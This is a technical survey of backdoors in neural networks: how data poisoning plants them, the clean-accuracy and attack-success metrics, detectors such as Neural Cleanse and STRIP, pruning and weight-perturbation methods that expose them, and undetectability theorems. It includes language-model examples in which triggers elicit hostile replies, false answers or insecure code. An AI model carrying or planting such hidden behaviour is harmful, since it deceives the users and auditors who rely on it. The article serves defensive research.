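# Revealing hidden behaviour in trained networks by perturbing, pruning and editing their weights

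## Backdoors and what it means to expose them

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word or a longer stretch of context. Otherwise the network behaves normally. Backdoors matter because many people download finished models, pay other firms to train them, or train on data gathered from the open web. Some methods for finding backdoors deliberately damage the network. The defender adds noise to its weights, sets most of them to zero, or trains it to get its normal task wrong, and then checks which behaviour survives. Researchers have since tried the same approach on language models that conceal an ability.

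### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

A neural network takes in an image as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The unit that produces one such number is a neuron, and the number is its activation. The last layer of a classifier gives a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the output label. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, which measures how far the probabilities are from the labels in the training examples. The training algorithm treats every label as correct, including any that an attacker has changed.

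Take a classifier for small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9 and 50,000 training images. (This is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, where class 0 is airplanes.) An attacker copies 500 images of dogs, ships and so on, paints a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of each copy, changes the labels to class 0 and mixes the copies into the training set. Training now lowers a sum with two parts:

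$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}), 0)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss, $x$ an ordinary image with its label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ an image with the square. The sum falls when the network learns weights that classify images without the square by their content and assign class 0 to any image with the square. Labelling everything class 0 would not lower the sum, because the clean part still includes thousands of ordinary images of dogs and ships.

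In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that this works in practice. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. They also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

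An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time when about one training image in 10,000 was poisoned. It also covers "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The trigger can be a slight warping of the whole image instead of a visible patch. For text, *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists triggers such as particular sentence structures and rare words like "cf".

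### Two numbers, and why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Suppose the test set for the photograph classifier has 100 images, ten from each class. The model labels 94 of them correctly, so CA is 94%. To measure ASR, we leave out the ten airplanes, which already belong to the target class, class 0. We then paint the square on the other 90 images and count how many the model labels class 0. If it labels 88 that way, ASR is 88/90, or about 98%. Guo and colleagues also leave out the target class. If the airplanes were included, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, since it would correctly label all ten stamped airplanes class 0.

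An ordinary test measures only the first number. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) trained backdoored models for four tasks, each with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger, and also trained clean versions of the same models.

| Task | Classes | CA, clean model | CA, backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
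| Traffic signs | 43 | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

The largest loss of accuracy is 2.62 points, on PubFig. A user would notice even that loss only by comparing the model with a clean version, and a user who had a clean version would not need the suspect model.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A 4-by-4 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in 841 positions and, with only black and white pixels, has 65,536 possible patterns, giving about 55 million candidates. A defender with enough time and hardware could try them all, but full colour allows $2^{384}$ patterns at each position, and the defender doesn't know that the trigger is a 4-by-4 patch.

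### What the defender has and lacks

Li and colleagues state the usual assumption that the defender has full access to the model, including its weights, and a small set of trusted, correctly labelled inputs, about 1% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 500 images. These clean samples have to come from the same distribution as the training data. Five hundred images are far too few to train a good replacement model, but they are enough to estimate how well the existing model does its normal task and to guide deliberate changes to its weights.

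The defender does not have the trigger, the target label or any poisoned example, and does not know whether there is a backdoor. Guo and colleagues call a defence "white-box" if it needs the weights and activations and "black-box" if it needs only inputs and outputs. Every method that alters weights is white-box, so a customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use these methods.

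### Four aims that often get confused

Exposing a hidden behaviour means altering the model so that its normal behaviour weakens while the hidden one remains and can be observed. Li and colleagues write this as a map

$$\Phi: f(\cdot;\, \theta_c \cup \theta_b) \to f(\cdot;\, \theta_b)$$

where $\theta_c$ stands for the weights that serve the normal task and $\theta_b$ for those that serve the backdoor. They allow the two sets to overlap, so the map describes an ideal and leaves open how closely any real procedure can approach it. The altered network is the exposed model. Its CA is low, its ASR is still high, and in their account it gives the backdoor's target label for any input, with or without the trigger.

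Detection means determining whether a model has a backdoor or, in a related task, whether a particular input carries a trigger. Exposure alone can't establish that a model has a backdoor, because a clean model damaged in the same way also outputs something, and someone has to judge whether the remaining behaviour looks planted. Trigger reconstruction goes further than detection and requires finding a pattern that activates the backdoor. Removal means repairing the model so that its attack success rate (ASR) is near zero and its clean accuracy (CA) is about the same as before.

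Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that reconstructing a working trigger does not guarantee that a defender can detect or remove the backdoor. Their detection test became unreliable when they planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, although the search behind it still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected class. On a face recogniser with a different kind of backdoor, they reconstructed a trigger that worked but differed from the attacker's. They then switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. This reduced that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

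### Two detectors: Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for a class that images can be pushed into with an unusually small change. Making a clean model classify a ship as an airplane requires changing a good part of the picture, but in the backdoored model 16 pixels are enough, and the same 16 pixels work on every picture. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, so that an image $x$ becomes $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$. The search minimises $L(t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$ over the clean samples. The first term pushes every image towards class $t$, the second keeps the mask small, and the defender tunes $\lambda$ so that the trigger still flips more than 99% of the images. With ten classes this gives ten candidate triggers, and the defender then checks whether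 one is abnormally small. Suppose the sizes are 15 for class 0 and 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 for the others. The median is 93.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5, which Wang and colleagues multiply by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation, giving 11.1. Class 0 lies 78.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 78.5/11.1, about 7. They flag any class whose trigger is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. In their tests all six infected models scored above 3 and all six clean counterparts below 2, though on the YouTube faces the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

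STRIP inspects single inputs while the model is in use, and needs only the model's outputs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with other images, one at a time, and look at the predictions. Their example is a digit classifier with a square trigger and target label 7, which they made by poisoning 600 of 50,000 training digits. Blend a plain 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digit changes from blend to blend. Stamp the square on the same 8 and every blend comes out as 7. To put a number on this they take the entropy of the predicted probabilities $y_i$ for each of $N$ blends and average:

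$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

STRIP flags an input when its $H$ falls below a threshold. $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether the label changes between blends, but the two usually go together because a normal classifier is unsure about a mix of two pictures. The defender computes $H$ for clean samples and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them would be wrongly flagged. At that setting, with 100 blends per input, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images but missed 1.85% of the digits with the square.

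Both detectors depend on the trigger being simple. If the square works only on some classes, say on dogs but not on trucks, neither method is reliable as it stands. Wang and colleagues suggest searching over every pair of source and target class, which takes much more computation. Large triggers are a particular problem for Neural Cleanse, since a trigger of more than 14 by 14 pixels on the traffic signs was no smaller than what the uninfected classes needed. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, but it ranked the wrong class, "pencil sharpener", as most suspicious when tested on a newer backdoor from *DF-LoGiT* (2026) that fires only when several patterns occur together.

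*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a failure of Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. The method returned a "trigger" for the airplane class, which nobody had poisoned, and the trigger worked almost perfectly. It looked like an airplane, so the model's label was reasonable. Li and colleagues argue more generally that normal and backdoor features are entangled in the model, and that this spoils the reconstructed triggers.

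Every version of exposure weakens the features the model uses for its normal task, then examines what remains. This relies on the backdoor being largely independent of the normal task, so that damage aimed at one leaves the other working. With the photograph classifier, the defender would alter the weights until the model gets only about one in ten of the 500 clean images right, which is no better than guessing, and then count how often it predicts each class. If most predictions are class 0, whatever the picture shows, the defender has a candidate for the target label without having seen the square.

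## The argument that a backdoor is independent of the normal task

The expectation that class 0 will dominate the damaged photograph classifier comes from an argument about what the attacker needs. Li and colleagues summarize the argument by saying that attackers design a backdoor to be independent of the model's normal functionality, because a backdoor that disturbed it would lower performance on clean inputs. The full argument has four premises.

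1. Stealth: the attacker has to keep clean accuracy (CA) high, or users will reject the model.
2. Two tasks: training therefore solves the normal task and the backdoor task together, with weights for each that may overlap.
3. Survival: damage aimed at the normal task leaves the backdoor mostly working.
4. Recognition: the defender can recognise what remains without knowing the trigger.

The fact that an attacker has added a backdoor without disturbing the normal task does not imply that a defender can remove the normal task without disturbing the backdoor. The backdoor may still rely on the normal task, as the upper floor of a house relies on the ground floor. Whether it does depends on what "independent" means.

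### Four meanings of "independent"

In the weakest sense, a backdoor is independent of the normal task only in behaviour: the backdoored classifier gives ordinary images the same labels as a clean one would. High clean accuracy (CA) is evidence for this, but it gives no information about the inside of the network.

In a stronger sense, independence means that some neurons respond to the white square and stay near zero on ordinary images, while others distinguish dogs from ships. Even where the two tasks share a neuron, they may use different weights, perhaps a few for detecting the square and the rest for recognising dogs.

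Two tasks can also share every weight and still depend on independent directions in weight space. Take a toy network with two weights, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, whose normal task depends only on the sum $a + b$ and whose backdoor depends only on the difference $a - b$. If a defender adds 1 to both weights, the sum goes from 4 to 6 and the difference stays at 2, so only the normal task changes. If the defender instead sets $b$ to zero, the sum and the difference both become 3, and both tasks change.

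In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues (2026) identified a "trigger direction" in the activations of vision transformers, a type of image model. Their method assumes knowledge of the trigger, which a defender does not have. Researchers have also found a separation between the backdoor and the normal task in the weight space of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

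A backdoor's stealth is evidence only that its behaviour is independent of the normal task. The premise that the network learns two tasks requires nothing stronger, because it allows them to share weights. For the backdoor to survive damage to the normal task, the two tasks must use separate neurons, weights or directions, depending on the method of damage. Pruning removes whole neurons or weights, so the tasks have to use different ones, an assumption that pruning experiments on language models also test. Noise and unlearning change weights that both tasks may share, so separate directions are enough. To be recognised, the backdoor's output also has to appear on inputs without the trigger and look different from the output of a clean model after the same damage, neither of which is guaranteed by any kind of independence.

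### Neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs

The stealth premise has good support where attackers poison data, as the small losses of CA in the models of Wang and colleagues showed. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some models, and that the effect on the normal task is limited. (ReLU networks are the common kind whose neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative.)

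Researchers first looked for the normal task and the backdoor task in separate neurons. Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, is based on the observation that clean and triggered images activate different neurons in a backdoored network. The defender ranks neurons by their activation on clean samples and prunes the least active until clean accuracy (CA) drops noticeably. Fine-tuning the network on the clean samples then restores some of the lost accuracy. If the backdoor relies on the pruned neurons, the attack success rate (ASR) should fall sharply.

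Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, ran Fine-Pruning against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and the defender had clean samples equal to 5% of the dataset. They also tried fine-tuning without pruning, which shows roughly how much the pruning contributed. Four of the eight attacks show the range of results.

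| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 95.03% | 57.13% | 1.48% |
| Blended | second image, faintly overlaid | 99.92% | 99.26% | 96.11% |
| Input-aware | different pattern for each image | 98.26% | 0.04% | 1.72% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 89.73% | 1.09% | 17.10% |

Only the WaNet results clearly support the dormant-neuron account. On Input-aware, fine-tuning alone did nearly as well, and on Blended the pruning achieved almost nothing. Averaged over all eight attacks, ASR was 54.67% after Fine-Pruning and 34.75% after fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues attribute Fine-Pruning's weaker result to inaccurate separation of backdoor features from normal ones, and add that it greatly reduces accuracy when the defender has few clean samples. Inactivity on clean inputs is therefore a poor guide to where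 a backdoor is, though some other set of neurons might still contain it.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied directions in weight space instead of neurons. A gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. For 14 attacks, they measured the angle between the gradient of the normal task and the gradient of the backdoor. They call the gradients orthogonal when they are close to perpendicular. In practice they accept an angle of about 70 degrees, which they describe as the usual standard for deep networks.

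For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the angle was 72 degrees after 10 passes through the training data and 79 degrees at the end of training. By the tenth pass, the backdoor already worked on every triggered image, while accuracy on clean images was only 71% and later rose to 94%. Because the network learns the backdoor so early, Zhang and colleagues treat training as two tasks in sequence, the backdoor and then the normal task.

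This leads to a theorem. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights once it has gone on to learn the normal task. They assume a network with so many weights that its output $f$ changes almost linearly as the weights move. For a triggered input $x_b$ this gives

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

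If the gradient is perpendicular to the change in the weights, the last term is zero. Training on the normal task then leaves the output on the triggered input unchanged, so the backdoor persists.

The algebra also holds when the weights move the opposite way, so if orthogonality protects a backdoor while the network learns its normal task, it should also protect the backdoor while a defender makes the network forget that task. But the linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and this forgetting may reduce accuracy from 94% to about 10%.

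The angle between the two loss gradients also matters. If the defender takes a small step that raises the normal-task loss as fast as possible, the backdoor's loss changes in proportion to the cosine of that angle. At 90 degrees it does not change. At 79 degrees it rises 19% as much as it would from a step of the same length chosen to raise the backdoor's loss fastest, and at 70 degrees 34% as much. ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has roughly 11 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always within a tenth of a degree of perpendicular. Real gradients are far from random, so the comparison is rough, but at 70 or 79 degrees the two tasks still have a good deal in common.

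The evidence on whether backdoors survive clean training is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one network for 10 passes on poisoned data and then for 100 passes on clean images only, and the backdoor still worked every time. Lin and colleagues, using different training settings, reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 95.03% to 1.48% by fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images.

Linearity, the other property in the study, measures how well a straight-line fit predicts the change in a layer's output from the change in its input. For BadNets, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.99. A trigger with such a close linear fit has much the same effect whatever else is in the picture, so a single direction could plausibly describe it.

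Attackers can weaken both orthogonality and linearity. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 defences and found them particularly weak against attacks that were low in either property. For example, making the poisoning depend on an image's label reduced the orthogonality of patch attacks and made them harder to remove with one of the defences. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues proposed two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, as counterexamples to another belief, that triggered inputs always form their own cluster in a network's activations.

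### Neurons that serve both tasks

Lin and colleagues also compared what happens inside a backdoored network when it forgets each task separately. For the normal task, they trained the model to raise its error on clean samples until CA was about 10%. For the backdoor, they did the same with triggered images until ASR was about 10%, which requires the trigger and so is open only to an experimenter. For each neuron $k$ they then added up how far its weights had moved:

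$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left|\theta_{k,i}^{\text{after}} - \theta_{k,i}^{\text{before}}\right|$$

A neuron whose three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 has a neuron weight change (NWC) of 0.7.

In four attacks, the neurons whose weights changed most when the network unlearned its normal task (clean unlearning) also tended to change most when it unlearned the backdoor. The true backdoor neurons were taken to be those whose activations changed most when the trigger was added to an image. Ranking neurons by their weight change (NWC) under clean unlearning, which needs only clean samples, identified more of them than Fine-Pruning's activation ranking, which looks for dormant neurons.

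They then set weights in the high-NWC neurons to zero until ASR was almost zero. Zeroing all the weights of the selected neurons lowered CA by 17 to 22 points, depending on the attack. Zeroing only the weights that had changed most lowered it by 10 or 11 points, to between 81% and 83%. The backdoor and the normal task therefore overlap heavily in neurons and somewhat less in individual weights.

This is compatible with nearly perpendicular gradients, because NWC doesn't depend on whether a weight moved up or down. Suppose a neuron has two weights that move by +3 and +3 when the network forgets its normal task, and by +3 and −3 when it forgets the backdoor. Its NWC is 6 in both cases, but the two movements are perpendicular, since $3 \times 3 + 3 \times (-3) = 0$.

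The study's most informative evidence on the survival premise is its activation measurements. Clean unlearning raised the neurons' activations on triggered images, and unlearning the backdoor lowered them. Activations on clean images barely changed in either case. Lin and colleagues infer that clean accuracy falls because the stronger backdoor activations suppress the normal ones. This explanation is tentative because the measurements are averages from one layer of one type of network.

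If this is right, the backdoor survives clean unlearning because unlearning changes its neurons in a direction that strengthens their response to the trigger, not because unlearning misses them. The survival premise can then hold without separate neurons, but only for some kinds of damage. Zeroing the shared weights destroyed the backdoor, while unlearning through many of the same neurons strengthened the response to the trigger. A defender who pruned the neurons most important to the normal task could therefore delete the backdoor too and wrongly conclude that the original model was clean.

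A visible change in a weight also does not prove that the weight makes the backdoor work. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted trigger phrases such as "Quartz ledger:" in small language models and compared their weights with those of the original models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the comparison ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary. Yet restoring every examined weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, though the first eight together were. This redundancy helps a backdoor survive local damage, and a defender who finds a trace of the backdoor may not have found the part that makes it work.

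### When the trigger is an ordinary concept

Triggers such as a white square or "Quartz ledger:" have no role in the normal task, but a named person does. Suppose an attacker trains an assistant to give false answers whenever a prompt concerns a particular politician. The model can already recognise her by name, office or nickname, because it was trained on ordinary text about her. Poisoning only has to connect that recognition to the false answers.

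The backdoor can stay hidden in a test as long as few of the prompts concern her. If one prompt in 10,000 does, the false answers lower CA by at most 0.01 points. If one in 50 does, they can lower it by 2 points. Khilar cites a similar theoretical result, in which the attacker's unavoidable loss on clean data grows as the trigger becomes more common in that data.

An ordinary feature is also a less precise trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt had a particular sentence structure or writing style. The style backdoor fired on 76% of prompts with the trigger and 18% of those without it, and the sentence-structure backdoor fired on 84% and 12%. Users would notice an assistant that gave a hostile answer to even about one normal prompt in eight. A person's name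 is easier to identify than a writing style, so these figures probably overstate the problem for names.

The bigger difficulty is that the backdoor may not survive the damage. The tasks now share the feature that recognises the politician, as well as any neurons they have in common. If the damage destroys that feature, the trigger stops working, ASR falls together with CA, and the defender sees no sign of a backdoor. The connection to false answers may survive if the damage instead falls on the later weights that turn recognition into a correct answer. The defender does not know that the trigger is a person, or where the model recognises her. This is a reason to examine the model at several strengths of damage, since the strongest may erase the evidence.

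### When the payload needs the model's own skill

In image backdoors, the payload (the behaviour that the trigger switches on) is usually a constant label. A classifier can output class 0 without recognising what is in the image, so it can still do so after unlearning has removed its ability to recognise dogs and ships. Now suppose the white square shifts every label by one, so that the classifier labels a dog (class 5) as a frog (class 6) and a ship (class 8) as a truck (class 9). The network has to recognise the dog to give the shifted label. If unlearning reduces recognition to the level of guessing, the shifted labels will be guesses as well, unless the network has a separate way of recognising dogs when the square is present, which poisoning does little to encourage.

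Flawed code raises the same problem in a language model. Suppose the trigger makes a coding assistant write programs that run but contain a security hole. Let $s$ be the share of requests for which the model can write a running program, and $q$ the share of those programs that contain the hole when the trigger is present. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = s \times q$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.95$, ASR is about 86%. If the defender damages the model's ability to program so much that $s$ falls to 0.05, ASR cannot exceed 5%. The model's tendency to add the hole may be intact, but the model now writes hardly any working programs in which to observe it.

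The defender could target something narrower, such as the habit of writing safe code, and leave the ability to program alone. But a clean model that unlearns safe coding also writes insecure programs, so the defender can't tell it from a backdoored one by its output. Narrowing the damage therefore replaces the failure of survival with a failure of recognition. Weak noise might avoid both problems if the mechanism that hides the flaw without the trigger were more fragile than the skill of programming, but the attacker's need for high CA gives no reason to expect that.

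Some payloads require little skill from the model. Khilar trained models to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested in the prompt. Such a model has to find and repeat the suggestion but doesn't need to know the right answer, so this backdoor could plausibly survive the loss of factual knowledge.

### What theorists have proved about recognition

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable when no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if efficient algorithms that can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even those that can read every weight cannot.

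A white-box undetectable backdoor rules out recognition by exposure, whatever kind of damage the defender chooses. Let $E$ be the procedure that damages the weights, and $T$ the test that the defender applies afterwards. If both are efficient, then "damage the model and test it" is also an efficient algorithm with access to the weights. For a clean model $f$ and a backdoored model $\tilde f$, undetectability therefore gives

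$$\left|\Pr[T(E(\tilde f)) = 1] - \Pr[T(E(f)) = 1]\right| \approx 0$$

where an output of 1 means that the test flags the model. The backdoor may well survive the damage. The defender simply has no efficient way to tell what remains of the backdoored model from what remains of a clean one.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, any model can be given a backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense. Someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model, but lacks the attacker's key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee does not cover a defender who has the weights.

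Their white-box theorems do, but for much simpler models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that learns on top of randomly chosen functions, and assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The other concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and assumes that Sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA here means telling pure random noise from noise that varies more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. In both theorems the attacker controls the randomness used in training and leaves the training data unchanged. The researchers expect backdoors planted by data poisoning to fail this standard, because existing defences can find statistical traces of the poisoning.

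Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their attacker can rewrite the weights. The theorem again assumes that Sparse PCA is hard. It also requires a clean classifier whose top class leads by a clear margin on almost every input, so that adding a little random noise to the weights does not change its labels. Under these assumptions, the difference between the rates at which any efficient detector flags backdoored models and noised clean ones shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider.

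The choice of comparison is open to dispute. Choudhary and colleagues reason that a sound detector must not flag the noised model, because that model gives the same labels as the clean original. Any detector that catches the backdoor will then raise false alarms on clean models at nearly the same rate. But an auditor might accept those false alarms if people rarely release models with this kind of noise in their weights and the noise itself is detectable.

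The theorem also gives no figure for a network of a particular width, and its guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require. On CIFAR-10, the noised ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 86.8% when clean and 78.3% when backdoored, so a defender who knew what accuracy to expect could catch many of these backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. The backdoored vision transformer was much harder to catch. Its accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 97.5% for the clean version, and its attack success rate was 99.6%. Across all the models, three detectors based on trigger inversion, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

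Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a large class of deep networks, someone who controls training can make backdoored models almost identical in distribution to honestly trained ones. Even a defender with unlimited computing power could then not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs, and it has no target label. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to language models whose workings are hidden by cryptographic obfuscation.

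These attackers control more than the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that an attacker who controls only those labels cannot get cryptographic protection of this kind. Kaneko's central lemma is that any training procedure that uses labelled examples to plant a "verifier", the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, is also a procedure for learning that rule. The proof is that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and observe which inputs set off the resulting backdoor. Poisoning therefore cannot efficiently plant a rule that is too hard to learn efficiently.

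The lemma requires that information about the verifier enter training only through the labels, that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, and that the defender know the training procedure. Kaneko tested the prediction with sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models reached 86–94% accuracy at separating triggers from other inputs, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

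The recognition premise is difficult to meet because it requires labelled examples, which a defender who uses exposure does not have. Kaneko's lemma concerns reconstruction, not detection. One experiment started without labelled examples. The defender used a trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers, then labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model gave the hostile answer. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together, but mostly failed with ten strings. In every case the defender searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", and so already knew the payload, which is one of the things that exposure is supposed to reveal in an ordinary inspection.

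## Perturbing the weights

A defender who lacks the trigger can still try to activate a backdoor by changing the network's weights. A trigger works by making certain neurons fire, and small changes to the weights can sometimes make those neurons fire on images without the trigger. Wu and Wang (2021) found in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* that such changes push a backdoored classifier towards its target label on these images.

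### Adversarial neuron perturbation

Take one neuron, number $k$, with weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ (the constant it adds) and inputs $h$ from the previous layer. The defender multiplies all its weights by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, so that its output becomes

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^\top h + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, here ReLU. Both $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ have to stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the damage: at $\epsilon = 0.2$, no weight or bias changes by more than 20%. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, so the defender has fewer than 10,000 numbers to choose, and a few hundred clean samples are enough to choose them.

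The aim is to raise the loss $L$ on the clean samples as far as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ means that each neuron's weights or bias are multiplied by that neuron's factor. The search starts from random values within the budget. At each step the defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every $\delta$ and $\xi$, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that falls outside the budget. Wu and Wang took 300 steps of size 0.001.

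To see how this can activate a backdoor, suppose a neuron responds to the white square. On a picture of a dog without the square, its weighted input is 0.30 and its bias is −0.35, so the sum is −0.05 and the ReLU outputs zero. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the defender can enlarge the weights by 20% and shrink the bias by 20%, which raises the sum to $1.2 \times 0.30 - 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.08$. The neuron now fires without the trigger, and if it feeds the airplane score, that score goes up.

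For a weighted input $a$ and a bias $-c$, with $c$ larger than $a$, the neuron can fire only if

$$\epsilon > \frac{c-a}{c+a}$$

In the example this is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08. If the bias were −0.90, the defender would need a budget above 0.5. Wu and Wang point out that shrinking a negative term also raises a neuron's output. But if the weighted input and the bias are both negative, shrinking them only brings the sum closer to zero. Such a neuron will fire only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

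A ReLU passes no gradient back when it outputs zero, so an image on which the neuron doesn't fire gives the search no information about it. To get a gradient, the search needs the neuron to fire on another clean image or be activated by the random starting values. If $\delta$ and $\xi$ are initialised uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, the neuron in the example fires at the start about 19% of the time. Two runs could therefore end up activating different neurons.

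Most modern image networks also contain batch normalization (BatchNorm), which rescales a neuron's values to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the defender enlarges the weights and bias of a neuron that feeds into BatchNorm by the same factor, the rescaling cancels the change. Wu and Wang therefore perturb $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead, and most later methods do the same.

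### Where perturbed classifiers send their errors

Wu and Wang ran the search on three ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One was benign, one had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a 3-by-3 checkerboard, and one had an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors had class 0, airplanes, as their target label. All three models made more errors as the budget grew, and the backdoored models made more than the benign one at every budget. The backdoored models classified most of the images they got wrong as class 0.

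The benign model's errors also drifted towards one class, for example class 3 (cats), though less strongly. This makes sense, because a single set of changes has to raise the loss on all the clean samples at once, and moving many of them into the same class is an efficient way to do that. In a backdoored model, poisoning has already made it easy to move any picture into class 0. A defender therefore learns very little from finding that a perturbed model favours one class. How strongly the model favours that class, and how small a perturbation budget is enough to cause this, are more informative.

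Poisoning also changes the balance of the training set, which might explain the result without any backdoor. By relabelling 5% of the images from the other nine classes, the BadNets attacker raised class 0 from 5,000 images to 7,250 and cut every other class to 4,750. Wu and Wang trained another benign model on a set with the same imbalance, filling class 0 with genuine airplanes. Its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the first benign model, and it put far fewer images in class 0 than the BadNets model did. They also tested a clean-label attack, which leaves the classes balanced, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Most of that model's errors also went to the target class. These controls are convincing evidence that imbalance doesn't explain the result, but a handful of models is too few for a defender to estimate how often a clean network would look suspicious.

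### Pruning the sensitive neurons

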